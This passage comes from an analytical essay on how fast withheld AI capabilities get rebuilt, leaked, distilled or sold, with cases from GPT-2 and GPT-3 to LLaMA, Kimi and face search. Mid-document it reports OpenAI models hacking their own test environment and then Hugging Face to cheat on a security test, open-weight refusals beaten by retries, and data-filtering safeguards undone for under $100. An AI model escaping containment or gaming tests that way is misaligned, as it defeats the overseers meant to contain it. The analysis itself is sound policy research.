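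Google gave the students the computing for free. It wanted researchers to write software for its own AI chips rather than NVIDIA's, and copies of GPT-2 helped advertise those chips. A developer that relies on training costs to slow others down may find that a hardware seller is willing to pay them.

Google also gave Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, computing that he valued at around $43,000. Leahy told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was about 80% of what he needed. The rest took him roughly 200 hours, some of which he spent on problems with Google's chips. He complained in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that nobody had documented these problems. In June he announced that he would publish his model unless someone changed his mind.

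OpenAI's policy staff called Leahy to explain how propagandists might use a model like his, but did not fully persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that laboratories would need time to make later systems safe and other researchers should get used to giving them that time. Leahy agreed and did not release his model, which turned out to be much worse than GPT-2.

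Several companies also held back. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs released no model larger than OpenAI had released. NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 but did not release the weights, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. The six-month delay therefore reflected more than the time needed to rebuild GPT-2, since several groups had done so sooner and chosen not to publish. The delay ended when one group published its model.

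Shevlane estimates that staged release kept malicious users who relied on downloads from getting a model like the full GPT-2 for about four to seven months. The added delay was shorter for a laboratory that could train its own model.

### What OpenAI said it learned from GPT-2

OpenAI and its partners used the time to study the model. In a survey described in OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-sized version and 6.07 for the quarter-sized version. Since the half-sized version was already public, OpenAI concluded that releasing the full one would add little. One partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

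*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes staged release as a way to allow time to weigh risks and benefits before releasing each larger model. OpenAI judged both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and later told a US government agency that the lack of significant misuse had made it confident enough to publish the weights. An employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed. Both reasons are plausible. But the lack of misuse is weak evidence on whether the delay prevented any harm, because spammers and propagandists don't seem to have made much use of the versions they could already download. GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be useful to them.

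### GPT-3: seven months for a rival, two years for the public

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling hosted access instead of releasing the weights. Sales would pay for research, few organisations could run a model that large themselves, and the company could cut off customers who misused the model.

Ben Cottier found in case studies for Rethink Priorities that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful deliberate copy was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022. Cottier counted it as equal to GPT-3, although it scored about 2% worse on average. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved. BLOOM, which anyone could download, followed in July. Cottier was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3 as of November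 2022, 30 months after the paper. The public waited 26 months for a substitute if BLOOM counts as adequate, and longer if it doesn't.

Money was the main obstacle. Cottier estimated that computing, including failed attempts, cost a total of $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Much of the saving came from newer chips. Electricity use also fell. *BLOOM* (2022) lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, 324 for OPT and 433 for BLOOM. A capability that only a few companies can afford to copy at the time of a pledge may be affordable for many more two years later.

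The second requirement was skill. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training the model on 992 specialised chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Training also repeatedly became unstable. The team found by experiment that it could often recover by going back to an earlier saved version and making smaller adjustments from there. Meta then published the team's logbook, so other groups could learn much of this without repeating the work.

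A larger computing budget can partly replace skill. Cottier estimated that a team with only $2 million for computing would have needed the talent and equipment of the top three to seven laboratories, because its budget would have left almost no room for mistakes. With $10 million, about four people with the minimum two years of collective experience might have been enough.

Secrecy about the details had smaller effects, mostly on weaker teams. Cottier estimates that the lack of ready-made training code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, by two months. A shortage of suitable data delayed EleutherAI by about another month. The published settings for GPT-3 saved anyone copying it around 8% of the computing. EleutherAI had free computing from a cloud company, but its largest model was still only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. These estimates come from one researcher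 and have wide ranges, but it makes sense that a company with experienced engineers can write missing code faster than volunteers.

Other companies published some of what was missing. In 2019, NVIDIA withheld the weights of its GPT-2-like model but released the training code. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that a high school student with enough money could use that code to train such a model. Improved versions of it later helped Meta, EleutherAI and the makers of BLOOM. So a company can respect another's wish to delay a model's release while still making later models much easier to build.

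### Speech cloning: a substitute already on sale

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system they trained on 60,000 hours of speech to imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Their paper, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), suggests that a larger model and more data could almost solve this task. It also warns that people could use VALL-E to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. Microsoft released neither the code nor the model.

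Outside programmers began posting their own versions of the code within weeks, and that August one of them published trained weights for VALL-E X, a multilingual successor. The recordings Microsoft had used were already public. Fraudsters did not need to wait for these versions, because ElevenLabs, a start-up with its own technology, opened a voice-cloning service to the public in the same month as Microsoft's paper. Within days, people were using it to make fake recordings of celebrities saying offensive things.

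Microsoft was firmer about the next version. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes the system as "purely a research project" and says there were "no plans to incorporate VALL-E 2 into a product". This covered only that system. Microsoft had announced a different voice-cloning service, "personal voice", in November 2023 for business customers it approved. That seems a reasonable way to serve legitimate users, but it means Microsoft was restricting voice cloning rather than staying out of it.

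OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in its products. In March 2024 it previewed the ability to copy any voice from a 15-second sample and let a few trusted partners try it. In the announcement, quoted by FlowingData (2024), OpenAI said it had not decided "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale". The preview was partly meant to encourage institutions to stop using voices to confirm people's identity, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024).

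By then ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning for 14 months. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters had received automated calls in a fake of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. OpenAI's restraint probably didn't delay anyone who wanted to imitate a relative or a politician on the telephone. Even if the company had launched Voice Engine as soon as it worked, fraudsters would have had access to voice cloning only a few weeks before ElevenLabs opened.

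Even if voice cloning was easy to get elsewhere, OpenAI's preview may have given banks a useful warning, and its restraint might have reduced fraud. OpenAI has far more users than ElevenLabs, and some of them would have tried a cloning feature because it was there.

### AlphaFold 3: scientists who wanted the code

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The system predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including potential drugs. The paper outlined the method in detail but included no working code. Scientists could use a free website for non-commercial research, but it had a daily limit and allowed only a short list of small molecules, so they couldn't test their own drug candidates.

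DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts, but its main reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's code was to protect Isomorphic's business. More than 1,000 people signed an open letter objecting that readers could not check or build on the results. Within days, DeepMind promised to release the code and weights for academic use within six months.

Two companies released similar models before DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 3. The Chinese technology company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Chai-1 correctly placed 77% of the small molecules in a standard test, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. DeepMind published its code on 11 November and let academics apply for the weights. Six days later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, which companies could also use freely.

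Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 was easier than rebuilding a similarly famous language model. Scientists have deposited protein structures in a public database for decades, so the data that would have been most expensive to produce were free, and several groups had already gained experience by reproducing AlphaFold 2. Demand also helped, because thousands of laboratories wanted the tool, and drug companies, which DeepMind's terms excluded, had good reason to pay for a replacement.

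DeepMind's promise may have reduced academics' incentive to build copies, since they knew they would soon have the original, but it did not reduce companies' incentive. A developer that withholds a dangerous capability with large legitimate uses can likewise expect others to try to rebuild it, mostly honest users who want it for ordinary work. Criminals can then use what those users publish.

### o1 and the value of knowing that something works

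OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The model reasoned at length before answering and was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI showed users only a summary of this reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It did not publish the training method.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed a similar model ten weeks after o1's debut. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the debut, it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and an account of how it had trained the model. R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1.

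DeepSeek's central step was fairly simple. It gave a model problems whose answers a computer could check, and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to encourage the reasoning that led to correct answers. An experimental version trained without worked examples improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same mathematics problems. The reasoning stage cost about $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the base model, excluding earlier experiments.

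DeepSeek had more to work from than the news that o1 existed. OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning on the model's reasoning, and that results improved both with more training and with more time to think. DeepSeek had also published the learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, which DeepSeek denied doing deliberately. The o1 announcement probably encouraged DeepSeek to put more effort into an approach it was already trying, but the 130 days between o1 and R1 don't measure how much time the announcement saved.

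The only published estimate of this effect concerns GPT-3. Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, estimated that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range from 1 to 18. GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than expected from the trend in computing, so a gain of several months is plausible. One DeepMind researcher told Cottier that a group there had begun to build larger models before GPT-3, but GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

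Cottier could not tell whether rivals were pushed by the paper, inside information or the excitement that followed. That excitement grew most some time after the paper came out, once OpenAI's first customers began posting what they had made with GPT-3. If the excitement pushed rivals, a developer that publishes a result but refuses to sell the product would encourage them less than one that publishes and sells.

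Announcing that a model is dangerous can also attract people to rebuild it. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, and that "it was much cooler to do something scary". Established researchers may instead have avoided the controversy, as NVIDIA seems to have done.

### What made the lags longer or shorter

How quickly a withheld model is rebuilt depends more on how many organisations can already pay for the work than on its price. Training cost explains much of the difference in how quickly others rebuilt GPT-2 and GPT-3, since a sponsor could easily cover $50,000 for two students but few could cover several million. It doesn't explain why R1 followed o1 so quickly, because R1 also cost millions of dollars. By 2024, several companies already had the chips, the staff and a strong base model to start from.

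Public access also depends on whether those organisations share what they build. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that other developers made before OPT-175B, none of which had widely available weights. DeepMind also held back its paper on Gopher for an estimated nine months, partly to delay wide access. If one of these developers had published its weights in 2021, the public would have waited about a year instead of two. Much of the delay from OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3 therefore depended on competitors also withholding their models, often for commercial reasons.

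DeepSeek, by contrast, published the weights of R1 at launch, so the public got them no later than DeepSeek's customers got the finished model.

### Withheld systems that nobody is known to have rebuilt

The table includes only systems with a known public equivalent, so the lags don't account for withheld systems that had none. Shevlane names several models that companies quietly withheld around the time of GPT-2. One is Pluribus, a program by researchers at Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University that beat professional players at six-player poker in July 2019. Facebook withheld the code because people could have used it to cheat at online poker.

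Hobbyists have posted partial versions of Pluribus, but no public copy seems to have shown comparable results against professionals. The computing for the original came to less than $150, so cost can't be the reason, and the method was in the paper, at least in outline. But few people have an honest use for such a program, and anyone who rebuilt it to win money would have good reason to keep quiet. The people Facebook was worried about may therefore have copies that nobody else knows about.

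The lags for GPT-2, GPT-3, downloadable VALL-E, AlphaFold 3 and o1 add up to 44 months, or about 9 months each. Pluribus has gone 89 months without a known public equivalent. Adding those months to the total, as Raff did for papers he never reproduced, gives one public equivalent per 27 months. No single rate can really describe systems as different as a poker program and a protein model, but the nine-month average is unreliable because it leaves Pluribus out.

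Most of the other withheld models were never copied closely either, because they became obsolete. Google did not release the weights of Meena, a chatbot it described in January 2020. About three months later, Facebook published the weights of a chatbot that people preferred, so nobody needed to rebuild Meena. Gopher also became obsolete without being closely copied. Cottier found that before OPT-175B, developers usually reached GPT-3's level by making small improvements to known methods, without trying to reproduce GPT-3. A search for exact copies would therefore miss most of the substitutes.

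Cottier knew of only two projects that set out to replicate GPT-3, and one of them, EleutherAI's, had not succeeded by the end of 2022. The smaller model EleutherAI published during the project was clearly weaker than GPT-3 but may have been good enough for writing spam.

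## When the weights are out: open release, leaks and copying through hosted access

The students, volunteers and companies that rebuilt withheld models had to train their own. Anyone who obtains a finished model's weights can skip that work. A promise not to sell the model then achieves little, because the developer no longer controls who uses it.

### Why a developer can't take weights back

A developer that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve the safeguards after an attack, or withdraw the model. As AISI points out, releasing the weights permanently removes all these options, because people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private computers that nobody monitors.

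In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Such rules might keep a future model off the internet, but they can't remove weights that are already public, such as GLM-5.3's, from the computers that hold them.

A model's trained refusals are released with its weights, but further training can remove them, and some barely work even before that. When AISI tested the hacking skills of open-weight models, refusals did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to overcome the refusals.

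Defenders sometimes benefit from this lack of control. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a security test. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it looked too much like an attack. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

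### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, and presented this as "further democratizing access" to AI research, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks.

Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It asked websites to take down copies, but this could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

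Training the largest version of LLaMA took Meta about a million chip-hours. Meta also reported that a smaller version beat GPT-3, a model more than 13 times its size, on most benchmarks. The leak therefore arguably gave the public its first freely downloadable model clearly better than GPT-3, 33 months after the GPT-3 paper.

The leaked files were awkward to use at first but became easier within weeks. By 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, had published software that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions much as a chatbot does. It cost them less than $600, most of it spent on example answers from one of OpenAI's models. At the end of the month another academic group presented Vicuna, which it had trained for about $300 on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

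*Runaway LLaMA* describes how the Stanford researchers published their data and code but withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Within days, an outside programmer had used the data and an unofficial copy of LLaMA to train a similar model on a single consumer graphics card, so withholding the weights probably delayed people by less than a week.

*Runaway LLaMA* argues that bad actors will use leaked weights, while conscientious researchers will respect the licence. After a leak, a formal restriction can therefore hold back defenders and legitimate companies longer than it holds back criminals. Meta removed most of that disadvantage in July 2023 by releasing LLaMA's successor for anyone to download and most companies to use commercially.

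In the invented example of the intelligence service, the chance of a leak was about one in ten per year. That might be reasonable for weights that stay on the developer's own servers, but it would be far too low for a model the developer sends to many outside researchers.

### Later leaks, and how well laboratories protect their weights

In January 2024 the weights of a model from Mistral, a French AI company, appeared online under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked them. Like LLaMA, the model leaked after its developer gave the weights to outsiders. A partner with only hosted access can lend out an account or share the model's outputs, but has no weights to pass on.

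Weights can also leak through suppliers. Fireworks AI runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 customers, and criminals broke into its systems twice in October 2026. The second attack began at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang 杨, 2026) reports that the attackers took a few customers' unfinished model weights and parts of their datasets.

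The thieves seem to have mainly wanted access to the models, not the weights. Yang describes a growing trade in stolen credentials, which criminals use to resell access to AI models while the victim pays the bill. Some victims' bills have exceeded $100,000 in a day. For a gang that wants to use a model now, a stolen account is probably more convenient than a stolen copy, though the host can shut the account down.

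Outsiders know little about how well the leading laboratories protect their weights. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to attack model weights, including bribing staff and compromising suppliers. It also defined five levels of security, the highest of which it considered unattainable at the time. The security standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In November 2026 Anthropic gave security as a reason for delaying its next model, so it evidently thought its security still needed work.

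Because we ​​​​ight files are large, developers can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves their systems. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Copying them would take about three hours at one gigabit per second, but 13 days at a hundredth of that speed. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025 to make a theft slow enough for staff to notice. The limits are less effective against an insider who can change the settings or someone who carries out a disk.

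The attacker may also be a model. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had first hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure to get out of their test environment. They did this to do well on a test, not to copy weights, but they still got through defences meant to contain them.

Theft by a state usually spreads a model less widely than a leak does. The people who posted LLaMA made it available to everyone at once, whereas an intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep both the model and the theft secret. Only that state gets the model sooner, and the developer may never find out. The lack of a public leak is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals don't have a model, but weak evidence that states don't.

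### Hardware, running costs and skill

Most people who can download a frontier model can't run it. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. A high-end consumer graphics card could hold about 2% of them. GLM-5.3 is also far too large for an ordinary home computer.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* guesses that a model as large as Mythos would need something like 100 H100s to run, costing about $10,000 a day. It concludes that releasing the weights of such a model would help the best attackers but wouldn't arm every teenager with an internet connection. The author warns against relying on the exact figures because Anthropic has not published the model's size, but the figures give an idea of who could afford to run one.

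Organised criminals could afford to run a Mythos-sized model. Uren reports that the US Justice Department links Scattered Spider, a loose group of hackers, many of them teenagers, to more than 100 break-ins and over $100 million in ransom payments. That is around $1 million per break-in, and running the model for a day would cost about 1% of that. But the group might not think it worth the money, because its leading members were known for talking IT help desks into letting them past security checks, which requires no software exploits.

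People who can't afford the hardware can pay a hosting company to run the model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. Hosting companies can monitor and ban customers, which restores some of the control lost in the release. But the original developer doesn't choose the hosts, and a criminal can look for the one that checks its customers least.

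Running costs can also be very low. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that both DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the older Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time. Each task cost $0.28 with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus. Hardware is therefore mostly a barrier to running a private copy of one of the largest models, and matters less to someone who will accept a cheap host or a weaker model.

It also doesn't last. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards lagged frontier models by one year. If the same lag held for hacking, a model comparable to Mythos Preview would run on such a card by about April 2027. The finding was about general ability, though, and small models may take longer to match Mythos at writing exploits.

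Lack of skill probably stops being a barrier sooner than lack of hardware, because one capable person can do the difficult part for everyone else. Gerganov's software saved thousands of LLaMA users from writing their own. Until somebody does this work, a developer that refuses to offer a finished product holds back people who would use an app but wouldn't rent a server and install a model on it.

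### Copying a model through its answers

If a company sells hosted access but keeps the weights, a rival can still reproduce part of a capability through distillation, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. The new model isn't a copy of the original, and it can't learn from answers the host refuses to give.

American companies made detailed accusations of this in 2026. In February OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, and that people linked to DeepSeek had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.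 That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce, so no single account needs to look suspicious.

The US government then repeated the accusation. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. In September three US security agencies said six China-based firms had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

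Rivals probably collected these outputs, but it is much less clear how much the outputs explain their progress. Uren reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that Kimi K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation". His view is more persuasive because OpenAI had been arguing the opposite. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects also thinks that people overstate the effect, and that distillation is becoming less useful as training methods change. Cloutier and colleagues describe a broader process in which rivals work out what a leading laboratory has done and rebuild it, and distillation is one of the things that speeds this up.

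Kratsios's accusation concerned Anthropic's Fable 5, and Moonshot had limited time to gain from that model. Because of the suspension in June, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July. Moonshot could have gathered millions of answers in that time for the last stages of training, but too late for them to have shaped the whole model. Answers from earlier Claude models could have played a larger part.

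The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weak results at writing exploits as support for the accusation. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, so a rival model trained on its answers would learn a lot about programming but little about hacking. The argument is reasonable, but open-weight models were generally behind at exploits, whether or not they had been distilled from another model.

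Results from Moonshot's next model suggest that a developer can acquire the missing skill on its own. On the company's test of exploiting real flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of tasks, and a version of its successor, trained about three months later, solved 90.5%. Moonshot attributed the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. If that is right, withholding a dangerous skill even from hosted access keeps rivals from copying it that way, but well-equipped rivals can still train it themselves.

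### Removing a capability before release

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep dangerous capabilities out of the model. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 with a plan to publish the weights by 4 November. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. It therefore removed security-related material from the training data and the reinforcement-learning exercises, but kept the general programming tasks.

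According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code and a short hint, and succeeded if it could run code of its choice on the target within three attempts. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks, compared with 81% for the released version.

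The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, so a criminal who downloads the model still gets a far better exploit writer than K3. Maier still thinks the comparison is valuable, because developers rarely publish results with and without a safeguard, and suggests that other developers could be asked for the same figures.

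Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it said K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Its figures are consistent with that. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored 85.7% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), and the cuts kept K3.1 Pro from beating that score. Publishing the weights would therefore probably give attackers little that they couldn't already download. However, a promise that depends on the frontier will permit more each year as the frontier advances.

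Biologists used the same approach with Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and its partners. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs. The developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, as Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* explains, and published the weights. The exclusion worked as intended at first, since Evo 2 performed poorly on human viruses.

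Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, then tested whether the gap would persist after further training. A small amount of training on a virus's close relatives restored the model's ability to represent that virus, even though the virus itself was absent from the training data. Data on more distant relatives helped only somewhat in one test and made no significant difference in another, even after much longer training.

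Wei and colleagues also tested predictions of how mutations affect viruses. Further training brought Evo 2 much closer to models whose developers had excluded no data, but the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements still reached only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. Better predictions of this kind are also far from enough to produce a working virus, which takes laboratory skill.

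These tests can't show exactly how much the exclusion weakened Evo 2, because nobody has trained the same model on the full data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made this kind of comparison by training protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. Leaving those proteins out did almost no damage elsewhere, and its effect on viral predictions was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much as they did with the full data, compared with 99% for other proteins.

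The protection was uneven and cheap to reverse. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and given the missing data, Maiwald and colleagues could restore the largest model's performance for at most about $80 of computing. They estimate that undoing a similar exclusion in a mid-sized language model would cost less than $100. Exclusion is still much harder to undo than trained refusals, and it holds back people who don't know how to retrain a model or can't get the data. But a competent research group can usually find viral sequences in public databases. Exclusion should work better where the missing data are private or expensive to produce.

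Some researchers are trying to confine a dangerous skill to a small part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this would give the developer two models, one with the skill for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. The developer could then publish the weights of the model without the skill and still keep a pledge to withhold the skill, as long as nobody stole the other model.

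## Face recognition and sexual deepfakes: products some firms refused and others sold

Weights and code are of little use to someone who can't program. Before a police officer or a jealous ex-partner can use a capability, somebody has to collect the data it needs, build a simple app around it, pay for the servers and find customers. A company that publishes a method but refuses to make the product withholds only this packaging. Large companies refused to make face search engines and sexual deepfakes, but smaller ones sold both.

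### Google and Facebook hold back face search

A face search engine takes a photograph of a stranger and finds other pictures of that person online, which often reveal their name. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said this was the only technology the company had built and then decided to stop. He was worried about "the union of mobile tracking and face recognition", according to GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet*.

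Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book on the subject, found that Facebook had made the same choice. In Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology*, she describes its engineers' prototype, a smartphone fixed to the brim of a baseball cap. It spoke the name of whoever the wearer looked at. Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive at Facebook's parent company Meta, told staff in 2021 that naming people at a dinner party this way was "hugely controversial" and needed a public debate, according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*.

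Google withheld the product but published an important part of the method. In 2015 its researchers described FaceNet, a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of 128 numbers. They trained it on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, until photographs of the same person produced more similar lists than photographs of different people. To identify a stranger, a computer converts a photograph of their face into numbers and looks for the most similar list in its database. *Face Recognition for the Masses* notes that FaceNet became the basis of many face recognition tools. By the end of 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had published free software based on the FaceNet paper.

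What remained was to collect a very large number of photographs and to be willing to sell the result.

### How Clearview AI and PimEyes supplied it

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, sells face search to the police. Its technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, had previously made Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photographs. He began by reading academic papers on AI, according to Hill's original article (quoted in Boykis, 2020, *Why don't we get the news we need?*). "I was standing on the shoulders of giants," he told Hill, who repeated the remark in a talk at UVA Law.

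Universities also gave away photographs for training. MegaFace, a University of Washington dataset, contained about 4.75 million pictures of 672,000 people from the photo-sharing site Flickr. According to Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021), thousands asked to download it, including Ton-That, Google, Facebook and Europol. Ton-That could have obtained the pictures for free, though his request doesn't prove that Clearview trained on them.

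Clearview also needed photographs to search, which it copied from public websites. One early source was the payment service Venmo, whose home page showed transactions with users' profile pictures. Ton-That's program visited the page every few seconds and collected millions of faces, Hill told EFF, a digital rights group. By early 2020 Clearview had 3 billion pictures. Google, Facebook, Venmo and LinkedIn sent letters demanding that it stop, but as far as Hill knew in 2023, none had sued. These companies had declined to sell face search, but they had encouraged people to post the photographs that made it possible.

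Hill calls what Clearview did "more of an ethical breakthrough than a technological breakthrough". If she is right, the refusals by Google and Facebook kept such a product off the market only until someone with fewer scruples decided to build it.

PimEyes, which two Polish programmers founded in 2017, sells face search to anyone. Basic searches are free. A subscription of about $30 a month shows where each picture appeared and allows 25 searches a day. The rules allow users to search only for themselves or for people who have agreed, but nothing stops them from searching for others. The company had about 12 employees when Allyn (2023) interviewed its chief executive for *'Too dangerous'*. The chief executive said its detection tools had caught only a few hundred cases of misuse, such as stalking or searches for children, but that count excludes any misuse the tools missed. One heavy user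 told Hill that he used PimEyes to find the real names of women in pornography, and later to look for nude pictures of his female Facebook friends.

PimEyes opened six years after Schmidt's statement, but Google's refusal doesn't explain the whole gap, because face recognition was much less accurate in 2011. If Google had launched a face search engine when it published FaceNet, the public would have had one about two years before PimEyes. Anyone who needed a good one had to wait longer, since Hill found that PimEyes did not work very well when she first tried it, some time after January 2020.

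### How many agencies came to use Clearview

Clearview tried to sell its app to hotels, property companies and billionaires before it began selling to the police. A security executive testing the app for a property company introduced Clearview to his former colleagues at the New York Police Department. The company then offered free trials to almost any officer with a work email address, and officers recommended the app to one another. A subscription could cost as little as $2,000 a year, while most competitors charged six figures.

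BuzzFeed News obtained data on searches from 2018 to February 2020 and identified 1,803 public bodies whose employees had used or tested Clearview, including police forces, the Air Force and public schools. Many of their leaders did not know that employees had used it. When reporters asked, 335 organisations confirmed that employees had tried the software, 210 denied it and 1,161 did not answer, according to FlowingData's *Public agencies using facial recognition software without oversight* (2021). The figure of 1,803 overstates regular use because it includes agencies that ran only one search or whose officers were only trying the app out. It also leaves out agencies that started after February 2020.

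Much of this growth came from selling face recognition as a ready-to-use product. Police had used the technology since the early 2000s, mostly to search mugshots and driving-licence photographs. Reason describes Clearview's customers as agencies that find it hard to set up themselves. An agency with no programmers could not have made use of the FaceNet paper in 2015, but in 2019 one of its detectives could start searching after filling in a form.

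Use of Clearview has kept growing. Police searches doubled within a year to 2 million, and the database reached 50 billion images, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* records a $9.2 million contract that a branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed with the company in September 2025. A year later the Interior Department planned to use Clearview to look for missing people, crime victims and suspects, according to Will (2026), *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*.

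A large government can also build its own app using photographs it already holds, so companies' refusals to collect photographs do not limit it. US immigration agents carry one called Mobile Fortify, which draws on more than 1.2 billion face images held by the government, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

### What the cloud companies promised

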